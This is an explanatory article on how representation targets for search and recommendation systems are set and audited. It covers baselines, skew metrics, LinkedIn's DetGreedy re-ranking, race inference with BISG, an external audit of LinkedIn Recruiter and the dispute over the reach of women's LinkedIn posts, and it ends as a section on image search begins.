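# Who sets the representation targets of search and recommendation systems, and how those targets can be audited

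## What a representation target is and what has to be decided to set one

Search engines, recommendation feeds and advertising systems select a few items from a very large pool of people, pictures, products or messages and show them in a particular order. Some operators also set a representation target, which is the share of the results, or of the audience, that the system is meant to give each demographic group. For example, a professional network may choose in advance the proportions of women and men that a recruiter sees when searching for accountants. An apartment advertisement may have to reach an audience whose racial make-up is close to that of a reference group. The groups are usually defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as sex, race and age, that the law restricts as grounds for unequal treatment.

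To set a representation target as a number, somebody first has to decide which groups count, what population to compare the results with, how much of the list the target covers and how large a miss is acceptable. These decisions can change the number a lot.

### From a pool of candidates to an ordered list

A search system retrieves the items that match a request, uses a model to score each one, and sorts them by score. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes the score as a measure of quality for the task at hand, usually relevance to the query. A recommender does much the same without a typed query, using a user's past ratings, views and clicks to estimate how much that user would like each item.

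The order matters because attention falls off quickly down a page. Users click more on higher items even when the lower ones are just as relevant (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022, *Fair ranking*). A small difference in estimated relevance can therefore become a large difference in who gets noticed.

Engineers can make a demographic adjustment by changing the data the model learns from, changing the model itself, or reordering the list after the model has scored it, which is called re-ranking. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) used re-ranking for LinkedIn recruiter search, partly because it works with any scoring model and can run as the last step. LinkedIn chose the target.

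The simplest of their algorithms fills the list from the top. If a group's target share is p, then of the first k places it should hold a minimum of p × k, rounded down, and a maximum of p × k, rounded up. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining member. Otherwise, it goes to the highest scorer from any group still under its maximum. Members of each group stay in their original order. With a 30 percent target for women, if men take the top three places, the fourth must go to a woman. With a 50 percent target, at least one of the first two places must go to a woman.

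The algorithm takes p as an input and works the same way wherever p came from. Geyik and colleagues mention that p could come from a legal mandate, a voluntary commitment, or the make-up of a baseline population. A "baseline" is whatever population a target is taken from.

### Who appears, and who gets to see

The two kinds of representation target need different evidence. One concerns who appears in the results, such as job candidates, borrowers, musicians or people in photographs. The other concerns who sees the results, such as the audience of an ad.

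When results list people, a place given to one candidate is not available to another. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the providers of items, who gain from exposure, from the subjects of items, such as the people in a stock photograph, who may gain nothing directly. It can be enough to meet a target for providers over many searches combined, but a target for the people in pictures may have to be met in each list, because a viewer who sees an all-male page of "CEO" images is not helped by a mixed page shown to someone else.

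With an audience target, the people counted are the viewers. Ekstrand and colleagues describe research on Facebook in which job ads reached audiences skewed by race and gender, even though the advertiser wanted an even spread, because the platform optimized for relevance and because of how the ad market worked. People outside the platform can look at a page of search results but can't see who an ad's audience is. This is one reason that checking Meta's housing ads, where a court settlement fixed the target, raises different problems from checking a candidate search.

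### One search, three baselines

Suppose a recruiter's search retrieves 1,000 people, of whom 300 are women. Women make up 40 percent of the occupation and 50 percent of the area's residents. The first page shows 25 people, 5 of them women. The baseline determines whether that is too few, and by how much.

The measure in the table is skew, which Geyik and colleagues define as the natural logarithm of a group's actual share of the top results divided by its target share:

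skew = ln(actual share ÷ target share)

A skew of zero means the list meets the target, and a negative skew means the group has too few places. Because the measure uses a logarithm, half the target share and double the target share are equally far from zero. If five of the 25 people on a list are women, their share is 20 percent, so against a 30 percent target the skew is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30), or −0.41.

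| Baseline | Women's share | Women due in the top 25 | Skew with 5 women | Chance of 5 or fewer in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 people retrieved | 30% | 7.5 | −0.41 | 19% |
| Everyone in the occupation | 40% | 10 | −0.69 | 3% |
| All residents | 50% | 12.5 | −0.92 | 0.2% |

(A warning for anyone comparing published figures: the example in the LinkedIn paper gives −0.3 as the skew of a group with half its target share. That is the base-10 logarithm. The natural logarithm, which the paper's formula calls for, is −0.69.)

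The argument for using the retrieved pool as the baseline is that, among qualified people, the chance of reaching the first page should not depend on sex. This works only if matching the search is a good stand-in for being qualified. The argument for using the occupation's workforce is that it comes from outside the company. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) gives the example of certified nurses in the United States, where women outnumber men by about 9.5 to 1, so a fair page of 25 nurses would include two or three men. It also gives the example of Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with at least three years' experience, a group no public statistic covers. The fallback is the vendor's own set of relevant results, and the metric then measures only how well the ranking matches what the vendor already had.

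The residents' share does not account for qualifications, which may suit pictures better than job applicants. Even for pictures, Ekstrand and colleagues leave open whether images for "CEO" should reflect the heads of Fortune 500 companies, all chief executives or the general population. More generally, they list four reasonable targets: equal shares, or each group's share of all providers, of the providers of relevant items or of society at large. They find that researchers have not agreed on which is better and have not studied the question much. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) gives a similar but shorter list of equal shares, shares of the whole collection and shares of the relevant items.

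Some designers average two possible targets. In 2022 the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of contests for search systems, held a fairness contest built on Wikipedia articles. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), a target copied from Wikipedia's current mix would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, equal exposure would have ignored real differences in relevance, and no good data exist on what the mix would be in a world without bias. So for gender the organizers averaged the mix among relevant articles with an equal split. In the recruiter's search, this would mean averaging 30 and 50 percent, which gives a target of ten women. The result matches the occupation's share only by coincidence. Both numbers in the average are open to dispute, and so is the result, but the organizers did publish their reasoning.

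### Groups, depth, tolerance and relevance

The example assumed two groups, but whoever sets a target for a real system has to choose the categories. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, sets out the options: every characteristic the law protects, only those for which data exist, or others that matter for the system, such as accent for a voice assistant. Each characteristic then has to be divided into groups. Colorado's insurance regulator, for instance, has insurers use only Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White. Finer categories reveal more but leave fewer places for each group. Three gender values combined with three age bands make nine groups, which on average get fewer than three places each on a page of 25. Under the rounding-down rule, a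 group with a target below 4 percent is not guaranteed any place on that page.

The operator must also decide how far down the list the rule applies. A cut-off of 25 makes sense where a page holds 25 results, but skew at 25 does not measure order within the page. It is −0.41 whether the five women are in places 21 to 25 or spread out from the top. An operator can instead impose the shares at every depth, as the re-ranking algorithm above does, or weight each place by the attention it is likely to get. Patro and colleagues note that attention-weighted methods let a group make up for missing top places with extra places lower down, while methods that impose shares at every depth usually do not. They also doubt that either approach captures what a candidate gains, because an employer may discriminate among equally visible people and a high place is worth nothing once the vacancy is filled.

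A target needs some tolerance because a page of 25 cannot hold 7.5 women. Under a 30 percent target, the closest possible lists have 7 or 8 women, with skews of −0.07 and +0.06. One way to set the tolerance is to use a statistical test like the one in the table's last column, which gives the probability of so few women if each place were a random draw at the target share. With the common 5 percent cut-off, the page with 5 women passes against the retrieved pool and fails against both of the other baselines. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a method that runs such a test at every depth of the list and corrects for the number of tests. The weakness of this approach is that it judges one list at a time. A thousand pages in a row with 5 women each would all pass under a 30 percent target, although together they are incompatible with it.

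A target can also reduce relevance. Raising the number of women on the page from 5 to 10 moves five men off it, and a target of half would move seven or eight. If the scores are good, the recruiter loses some relevance, and how much depends on the baseline. In tests on search systems, *A Conceptual Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Search* (2019) found that the systems with better relevance did worse against a target of equal shares but tended to do better against one that matched the collection's own mix. An objection that a target reduces relevance too much is therefore partly an objection to its baseline. The loss is also not always real. Ekstrand and colleagues cite techniques that improved both accuracy and fairness, and an argument that the apparent trade-off often comes from bias in the data used to measure accuracy.

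### Who usually decides

The operator's own staff mostly set the target. Geyik and colleagues say that adoption in practice depends on agreement among the company's product, legal, public relations, engineering and AI teams. In *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, published by the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit that brings companies together with academics and civil society groups), McCullough and Villeneuve write that defining "fairness" for an assessment often falls to the statistical team, with little or no involvement of the people the system acts on.

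Those people are the affected community: anyone whose visibility or opportunities depend on the system, whether or not they use it. "Stakeholder" is a wider term that also includes the operator, the people searching and third parties. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, give examples of less direct stakeholders, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a streaming service recommends somebody else's recording of their song, or children who receive the books that a system suggested to their teacher. Some third parties have legal authority, such as anti-discrimination agencies in hiring. According to Burke and colleagues, the fairness metrics in the research literature were generally not developed in consultation with any of these people. They also cite a study of industry practitioners, most of whom had little leeway to consult broadly even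 where they thought it would help.

McCullough and Villeneuve want organizations to define fairness together with communities, and they offer a scale for judging how serious an organization is about doing so. At the lowest level, the organization consults people through a questionnaire, but its team makes every decision and participants may never hear the result. At the next levels, the team involves participants in group discussions, then collaborates with them on the design. At the highest level, participants determine the process with the team's input. The guidelines also warn of "participation washing", in which an organization uses a consultation to manufacture approval.

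### Finding out who belongs to which group

All of this requires knowing, or guessing, people's sex or race. The direct way to find out is to ask. Bogen reports that experts strongly recommend self-reported data, and that LinkedIn and YouTube both run voluntary surveys. But response rates tend to be low, and some communities decline more often than others, which can by itself shift a target. If half the women in the recruiter's search had stated their sex but only a third of the men, women would make up about 39 percent of those who answered instead of 30, and the target for the page would seem to be nearly ten women.

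The alternative is demographic inference, which means estimating a characteristic that a person has not stated. The standard American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the racial make-up of the place where a person lives, taken from the census, and updates it with how common the person's surname is in each racial group. For race r, surname N and location G:

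P(r | N, G) ∝ P(r | G) × P(N | r)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one. Suppose a neighborhood is 60 percent White and 40 percent Black, and one in a thousand White people and three in a thousand Black people have a certain surname. The products are 0.6 and 1.2 per thousand, so the method gives a resident with that surname a one-third chance of being White and a two-thirds chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses the method to study Los Angeles because California, like the vast majority of states, does not ask for race when people register to vote. Other researchers have applied it to policing, lending and evictions.

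*LSTM+Geo with xgBoost Filtering* (Chalavadi, Pastor and Leitch, 2025) measured BISG's accuracy on a large voter dataset at 82.9 percent, against 88.7 percent for the paper's own neural network model. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), a benchmark on voter files from California, Florida, North Carolina and Georgia, also found machine learning better at classifying individuals, but the performance of every method varied substantially from state to state. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2023) found that BISG's errors correlate strongly with demographic and socioeconomic factors. Such errors matter more than random ones, which would partly cancel in a count of shares. If BISG tends to miss better-off Black candidates, and a ranking's scores favor better-off candidates of every race, the estimate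 will be worst at the top of the list, where the target applies.

An analyst also has to decide whether to count each person's probabilities as fractions or to assign the person to a group whose probability passes a threshold. Bogen gives the example of a surname and zip code that yield 73 percent White, 22 percent Black, 4 percent Asian or Pacific Islander and 1 percent Hispanic. With fractions, a hundred such people add 22 to the Black total. With a 50 percent threshold, which Meta adopted for its own measurements, all hundred count as White. Fractions understate a gap whenever the errors are correlated with the outcome, while a threshold can err in either direction depending on where it is set. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that in loan data from the online marketplace Lendio, BISG fractions put the racial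 gap in approval rates at 1.4 percentage points, where a method based on photographs put it at 2.3. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that estimates of disparity are highly sensitive to an arbitrary choice of threshold. These studies concern approval rates, not ranked lists, but an auditor counting groups on a first page of results would face the same choice.

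Ekstrand and colleagues advise against inferring gender from names or profile pictures, because it is error-prone and takes from people the control of their own identity. The first of McCullough and Villeneuve's four principles is self-identification, and the others are shared definitions of fairness, opt-in consent that people can later withdraw, and analysis that starts from the groups most at risk. They accept that self-identification means smaller samples, and they concede that inference is cheaper and can cover people whom surveys miss. The harms they list include leaks of sensitive data and its reuse for purposes such as ad targeting. Bogen is somewhat more open to inference, noting that it is one of the few ways to look for bias in consumer credit, where the law prohibits lenders from collecting some of this data. Bogen still considers it risky even when it is accurate, since a correct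 guess can expose something a person meant to keep private. Asking for consent does not fully solve the problem, because the measurements will still be inaccurate if groups opt out at different rates. Inferred data may also count as personal data under European and California law.

Bogen suggests producing only group totals, so that no individual is given a lasting racial label. That may be enough for an audit, because measuring skew requires only each group's share. But re-ranking requires knowing each person's group in order to place them, so enforcing a target is more intrusive than checking one.

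Official support for these methods in the United States is also less secure than it was. When Bogen wrote in May 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was using BISG probabilities in its fair-lending work. The bureau has since rolled back longstanding protections against lending discrimination, and a civil rights group has filed a second lawsuit over the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

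### What an audit can check

In an internal audit, the operator checks its own system. In a commissioned audit, the operator pays a reviewer to check it. In an independent audit, outsiders with no tie to the operator, such as academics or journalists, check it. More independent auditors tend to have less access. Outsiders can often run only a black-box audit, a test that uses only what an ordinary user or customer can see.

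A black-box auditor with an account could run the recruiter's search and guess the sex of each of the 25 people on the first page. The auditor would count 5 women but, without knowing the baseline, could not tell whether the skew is −0.41, −0.69 or −0.92. To verify a target set from the retrieved pool, the auditor needs the target itself, the number of women among the 1,000 people retrieved, the source of the gender labels and a record of the lists that recruiters saw. For an audience target, the auditor cannot even see the list of people reached.

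Those records are enough to calculate whether the system met its target, but a system can meet its target exactly even if the target isn't defensible. Suppose the operator requires 7 or 8 women on the first page, to match their share of the retrieved pool. Women are 40 percent of the occupation, so a search that drew evenly on it would have retrieved 400 women, not 300. The shortfall may have arisen because women in the occupation are less likely to use the site, because the recruiter's filter dropped people with a career break, or because the retrieval step processes women's profiles less accurately. Pitoura and colleagues observe that a rule of proportional shares preserves the ratio in the input, so this target would carry the shortfall onto the first page whatever its cause. McCullough and Villeneuve make the general point that a system can satisfy a statistical definition of fairness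 and still reproduce existing inequities.

To audit the target itself, an auditor therefore needs the reasons for the baseline, the alternatives that the operator rejected, and some account of who had a say, none of which appear in a log of results. McCullough and Villeneuve ask organizations to publish the definitions of fairness and unfairness they work with, which would be a start. An operator could also go further with little extra work because, as Burke and colleagues note, it can measure how a system serves different stakeholders without feeding the results back into the algorithm. A company that uses the retrieved pool as its ranking baseline could still report how its results skew relative to the workforce and to residents, and let others argue about which figure matters.

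## LinkedIn recruiter search, where the company chose the target

LinkedIn sells employers a search tool called Recruiter, which takes job titles, skills and a location and returns a ranked list of LinkedIn members. In 2018 LinkedIn tested a version in which the top results had to match the gender mix of everyone the search had retrieved. It then gave that version to every Recruiter user worldwide. Geyik and colleagues, who built the system at LinkedIn, described it in 2019 as the first large-scale system of its kind in hiring.

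### Why LinkedIn chose the retrieved pool

Geyik and colleagues justify the target partly by the company's stated goal of creating economic opportunity for every member of the global workforce, and partly by its customers' keen interest in finding diverse candidates. They add that the rule was easier to explain than one based on tests of statistical significance, and that it kept search results consistent with other figures recruiters might see. A recruiter who looked up the gender mix of sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, would see the same mix at the top of a search for them. Geyik and colleagues also present the target as a form of equal opportunity, assuming that anyone who matches the search is qualified.

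Most of these reasons concern the people who buy the tool. The teams whose agreement the paper calls a prerequisite are all inside LinkedIn, and the paper describes no consultation with job seekers, advocacy groups or regulators. Geyik and colleagues treat the choice of proportions as unsettled and list the "social question" of how to make it for different applications as future work, although LinkedIn was already applying its own choice for every Recruiter customer.

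### Filling ten places with DetGreedy

LinkedIn deployed DetGreedy (short for "deterministic greedy"), the simple algorithm with a minimum and a maximum for each group at every depth. It is deterministic because the same input always gives the same list, and greedy because it fills each place with the best candidate allowed there, without looking ahead.

Suppose a search retrieves a pool that is 40 percent women, and the list has ten places. The top four women score 0.88, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.75. The top eight men score 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80. Sorting by score alone would fill the list with eight men and two women.

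With a target of 40 percent women, the first three places would include 1.2 women, so the list must have one or two. Each place goes to the higher-scoring candidate unless that would leave the other group below its minimum.

| Place | Women required so far | Men required so far | Best woman left | Best man left | Place goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | Man, on score |
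| 2 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Man, on score |
| 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Woman, to reach the minimum |
| 4 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | Man, on score |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Woman, to reach the minimum |
| 6 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Man, on score |
| 7 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 0.79 | 0.87 | Man, on score |
| 8 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 0.79 | 0.85 | Woman, to reach the minimum |
| 9 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Man, on score |
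| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | Woman, to reach the minimum |

The finished list has four women and six men. Two men, with scores of 0.83 and 0.80, lose their places to women with 0.79 and 0.75, and the average score on the list falls from 0.877 to 0.868.

Because the men in this example score higher, every woman enters at the last place the rule allows. Counting from the top, women's share of the list reaches 40 percent only at places five and ten. An auditor could therefore find a group slightly below its target near the top of the list even when DetGreedy has followed its rule exactly.

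Geyik and colleagues prove that with two or three groups DetGreedy always satisfies the minimums, as long as no group runs out of candidates. With four or more groups it can fail. Suppose two groups have targets of 40 percent and two have targets of 10 percent. If each small group has one of the top two scorers, the small groups take the first two places. The minimums then require a candidate from each large group in the top three, but only one place is left. Geyik and colleagues also propose three algorithms that are more cautious, and prove that one of them never fails. In simulations with up to ten groups, these came closer to the targets than DetGreedy but lost more relevance. LinkedIn deployed DetGreedy because it was simple, kept the most relevance and only had to handle gender. DetGreedy could miss the minimums if a target covered four racial groups, or gender and age together.

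The system also needs each member's gender, which LinkedIn inferred. As the search engine retrieves candidates, it counts how many are of each inferred gender, and these totals become the target for that search. The system then re-ranks the candidates twice, once after each of its two scoring models, before the recruiter sees the first page.

### LinkedIn's own test

The 2018 experiment ran for three weeks and covered hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half got re-ranked results, and the other half got results sorted by score alone.

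LinkedIn judged the lists by MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group. On a page with 5 women among 25 candidates and a 30 percent target for women, women have a skew of −0.41 and men +0.13, so MinSkew is −0.41. MinSkew is never above zero, because if one group has more than its share, another has less.

Averaged over all searches, MinSkew for the top 100 places rose from −0.259 to −0.011. If LinkedIn used natural logarithms, as in the paper's formula, the worse-off sex rose from about 77 to 99 percent of its target share. With base-10 logarithms, as in the paper's worked example, the increase would be from about 55 to 97 percent. The proportion of searches that met the minimum for both sexes at every depth rose from 33 to 95 percent.

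Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and got about as many positive replies, with no statistically significant change in either. The company could therefore conclude that its customers had not lost anything measurable. But these totals combine men and women, so they don't show whether the women who moved up the list heard from more recruiters, which is presumably the point of moving them.

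### Equal treatment and product equity

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) splits the company's idea of fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity".

When an AI system allocates something scarce, such as a place in a recruiter's results, equal AI treatment means predictive parity, which means that people with the same score should on average have the same real-world outcome, whatever their group. If 30% of men with a certain score reply favorably to a recruiter, but 40% of women with that score do, the model is scoring women too low. Product equity covers changes the company makes to the product around the model to make outcomes less unequal. LinkedIn's examples include "diversity nudges", which alert a recruiter that a search has few women and suggest broader criteria, and an option to hide candidates' names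 and photographs.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues imagine a search that returns 80 men and 20 women for a job where women are 20 percent of the qualified people. A model that treats everyone equally will produce that list. They accept that equal treatment can preserve the status quo, and call this approach a conscious choice. They think the AI should not add to an existing imbalance, and that the product as a whole should reduce it.

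Equal treatment in this sense permits the use of gender data. The case study is People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests further profiles to someone viewing one. Its model scored women too low, with a gap of 13.3 percent on LinkedIn's measure of predictive parity. The best method without gender data reduced the gap to 10.7 percent. Adjusting the scores by gender eliminated it in offline tests, and in a live experiment the adjusted model also raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2 percent. LinkedIn treats this use of gender as a last resort, after looking for the cause, trying methods that avoid demographic data and checking for side effects such as unwanted messages to women.

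The 2023 scheme classes the re-ranking of recruiter results as product equity. The label is a little odd, since matching a candidate pool that is 20 percent women gives women no more than 20 percent of the places. But it affects who chooses the target. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that AI engineers lack the context to trade equality against equity and should not have to, and that equity measures need user research, product knowledge and close oversight. That moves the choice away from the people who build the model but keeps it within the company.

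The framework describes plans to draw on feedback from members, customers, advocacy groups and social scientists, and to "explore" audits by vetted external experts. The paper does not name any group that LinkedIn consulted about the recruiter target or report what any group advised.

### An audit from outside

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues tested the recruiter search without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. The team, from Stony Brook, the University of Southern California and Princeton, believed this was the first independent study of the tool. LinkedIn says 5.7 million hiring staff at 1.1 million companies use the tool. The team presented the work at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference.

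The auditors could not get full access to Recruiter, which LinkedIn sells to established companies, after a meeting with a representative, for many thousands of dollars per recruiter per year. They used Recruiter Lite instead, which costs $170 a month after a free trial. A Lite account identifies only people within three connections of its owner, a group the auditors estimate at about 4.5 million members, and shows everyone else as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member". The sample therefore depends partly on whom the owner knows. The owner can view 2,000 different candidates a day and the first 1,000 results of any search, but cannot see who is looking for work.

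Between December 2024 and May 2025, the auditors collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries. Forty were plain job titles from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, such as "civil engineer", which they searched in the New York area on five consecutive days, collecting the top 200 results each day. The other 38 were long, specific queries that an OpenAI model drafted from real job postings. The auditors narrowed each of these by hand, aiming for fewer than 1,000 results. This let them see nearly the whole retrieved pool and so estimate the target that LinkedIn had published.

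The auditors inferred gender from first names, using Social Security records and then two commercial services, which left 2.3 percent of candidates without a label. Two of the auditors also labeled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photographs where available, and agreed with the automatic labels 95 percent of the time. Race was much harder to infer. Without home addresses, the auditors could not use BISG, so they relied on software that guesses race from first and last names. With four categories, human labelers agreed with the software only 65.5 percent of the time. With two categories, non-Hispanic White and everyone else, agreement rose to 72 percent. If the human labels were correct and the software mislabeled both groups at the same rate, a true difference of ten percentage points would show up as about four.

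LinkedIn itself lacks race data for most of its U.S. members, because only about 6 percent have stated their race or ethnicity in Self-ID, its voluntary survey. Behzad and colleagues describe the company's method for estimating the rest, which combines BISG with the survey answers to produce probabilities for each person. The method encrypts these probabilities, adds them up into group totals and then discards them. It uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's entry from a total. Because the method yields only group totals, LinkedIn could use it to measure skew by race but not to enforce a racial target.

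### What the auditors found

In nearly every specific query, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The shortfall shrank lower in the list, and Behzad and colleagues report almost no gender gap after about rank 75 to 100. They then tested whether average MinSkew matched LinkedIn's published figure of −0.011 and found it significantly worse at every page boundary down to rank 100. The table shows those averages alongside women's skew in the two kinds of query and women's skew when the auditors shuffled the candidates at random.

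| Top places | Average MinSkew | Women's skew, job titles | Women's skew, specific queries | Women's skew, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | −0.253 | −0.144 | −0.105 |
| 50 | −0.278 | −0.111 | −0.095 | −0.089 |
| 75 | −0.247 | −0.109 | −0.093 | −0.100 |
| 100 | −0.213 | −0.104 | −0.090 | −0.072 |

The audit also repeated the same searches from day to day. A recruiter may take several days to fill a job, so a candidate who drops off the first page overnight may lose chances, and a single day's results would not show this. The auditors define churn as the proportion of a group's members in the top places on one day who are no longer there on a later day. In the job-title searches, 39 percent of the women in the top 25 were gone a day later, compared with 34 percent of the men. After four days, the figures were 81 percent for women and 73 percent for men.

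Behzad and colleagues estimate that women's churn in the specific queries exceeded men's by about 0.07, or seven percentage points, in both the top 25 and the top 50. Their regression, which allows for churn rising over time, gives a difference of 0.071 for the top 25 but only 0.037 for the top 50, and no difference for the top 75 or 100. They cannot tell whether someone left the list because an employer hired them or because the ranking changed. LinkedIn's published fairness measures do not cover this kind of instability, so women's churn could be higher even if the company met its target every day.

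The results for race showed no consistent pattern. White candidates were overrepresented in some of the specific queries with the fewest hidden profiles and underrepresented in others. Compared with the national workforce in each occupation, they were underrepresented in nearly all the job-title searches. The auditors draw no firm conclusion from either comparison because of the quality of the labels and the mismatch between national figures and a New York search.

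### Reading the audit's numbers

The MinSkew test shows that the lists do not keep closely to the target, but not that they disfavor women. MinSkew can only be zero or negative, so chance variation in either direction lowers its average. In the random orderings, women's skew alone averaged −0.105 in the top 25, and MinSkew must average at least as low as that. A shuffled list would therefore probably fail the comparison with −0.011 as well.

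The evidence that women do worse than chance comes mostly from the first page. There, women's skew in the job-title searches was −0.253, more than twice the figure for random order, while men's was slightly positive. By rank 50, women's skew was close to that of random order. Results also varied widely between queries. For the specific queries, the standard deviation of women's skew in the top 25 was 0.39, much larger than the difference from random order.

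The auditors take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn still applies some gender-aware re-ranking. This doesn't follow, because the gap has to shrink. A list's running share of women must equal the pool's share by the time the list runs out, and six of the eight queries with the most complete data had fewer than 200 candidates. In a pool of 111 people, the top 100 are nearly everybody. The averages do not fully support near parity at rank 100 either. In the specific queries, women's share of the top 100 was still 5.3 percentage points below their share of the pool, against 2.2 points for men. (Both sexes can fall short together because some places go to people whom the auditors could not see or label.)

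DetGreedy would do much better than a shuffle at that depth. Although Behzad and colleagues describe it as always choosing from the most under-represented group without comparing scores between groups, the published algorithm does compare them, so it can leave the lower-scoring group almost one place short at any depth. On a page of 25, a group with a 27 percent target might get six places instead of 6.75, a skew of −0.12. The auditors correct for rounding using the closest achievable count, not the lowest one the rule permits, so some of the shortfall on the first page could come from DetGreedy working as designed. By rank 100, a missing place gives a group with a 30 percent target a skew of only about −0.03, so rounding cannot explain an average of −0.213.

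So either LinkedIn was no longer applying the 2019 rule as published, or the auditors' data did not match the company's. The latest public description of the ranking system was several years old, and the 2023 framework refers to the re-ranking as prior work without stating whether it was still running. The auditors also saw sharp dips and peaks in skew around page boundaries, which they could not explain. A rule applied page by page might produce a similar pattern, but it should also bring skew close to zero at the boundary, and average skew there was well below zero.

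LinkedIn infers gender by its own method, and its ranking includes the anonymous members whom the auditors had to drop. Behzad and colleagues respond that Lite users cannot contact those members, so their presence would not help in practice. That is a fair point about what a recruiter experiences, but it doesn't settle whether the algorithm met its target. Only 38 of the queries were specific, so the 72 in the MinSkew test must include at least 34 plain job titles. For those, the auditors could not see the full pool from which LinkedIn takes its target.

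Only 12 queries had both a complete list and less than about 1 percent of candidates hidden. The auditors used these for their most careful plots of skew, in which women consistently fared worse than men, even after the correction for rounding. Eleven of the 12 queries were for jobs in software, data, design or AI research, so extending the result to nursing or retail would be risky.

### The access that the auditors asked for

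Behzad and colleagues end with four requests to LinkedIn. First, they want a programming interface to the search, under fair-use terms that do not require a personal account or an expensive subscription. Second, they want documentation of the current ranking and re-ranking methods. Third, they want demographic labels in a privacy-preserving form, or at least group totals by state or metropolitan area. Fourth, they want test profiles hidden from real recruiters, so that researchers could change one detail of a candidate and see how the ranking changed. The auditors had considered creating test profiles themselves, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult, and showing fake candidates to real employers raised ethical objections.

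The documentation would probably be the easiest for LinkedIn to supply and would resolve the most uncertainty, because auditors could use a dated statement of whether DetGreedy is running to decide which rule to test. The interface and the labels would remove most of the doubts about hidden members and mismatched pools. None of the four requests concerns the choice of baseline, so LinkedIn could grant them all without explaining why it still prefers the retrieved pool, if it does. It can also refuse them all where laws such as the European Union's rules on researcher access do not apply.

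### The dispute over women's posts

In the same month, LinkedIn faced a public argument about another of its ranking systems, the feed of posts that members see. Women had begun changing their profile gender to male, and sometimes their names or photographs, to test whether their posts would reach more people. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, reported that Lucy Ferguson changed her name for 24 hours and saw impressions rise 818 percent compared with the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting, and the number of people she reached rose 220 percent. A reporter for the news agency AFP tried it too, according to Mathrubhumi, and her posts got thousands more impressions than in the week before.

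Others had different results. Cass Cooper, a Black writer, lost reach when she posed as a white man and lost more as a Black man, according to Business Report (2025). The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* drew on a review of hundreds of posts and comments and found that some users of both sexes saw no meaningful change.

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI and a co-author of the 2023 framework, replied in a statement quoted by Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* Jain wrote that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. Jain added that staff had tested a number of the disputed posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution. According to TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*, the company also argued that comparing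 two snapshots of one's own posts does not establish bias.

The company is right about the snapshots. Each woman compared different posts from different weeks, with no control, and people with dramatic results had more reason to publish them. A post about the experiment itself might also attract unusual attention. Results as large as 818 percent are better evidence of how much reach varies from day to day than of an effect of gender.

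The statement that gender is not an input is weaker evidence. Hinchliffe accepts that it is probably true but points out that signals such as job position and network could still favor men, because men have an advantage in business generally. LinkedIn's work on People Also Viewed supports her point, because that model scored women too low and the gap barely closed until engineers used gender to correct it. Jain's mention of internal tests answers the complaint more directly, but the quoted statement gives no figures, sample size or method. The 2023 framework already applies predictive parity to people who post in the feed, so LinkedIn could publish whether women's and men's posts with the same score get the same response.

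An outsider who repeated the experiments today would be testing a different system. In March 2026 LinkedIn published a technical account of a feed rebuilt around large language models, which PPC Land (2026) called the company's most detailed disclosure yet about how it ranks content. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that in November 2026 the company described another model, which selects posts from people a member does not follow.

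## Pinterest and image search, where the target concerns pictures of people

LinkedIn could base its target on the people a search retrieved, because they were all possible candidates for a job. An image search for "CEO" or "wedding makeup" has no candidates. Any harm falls mainly on the viewers, who may get a wrong idea of who does a job, or may scroll far without seeing anyone who looks like them.

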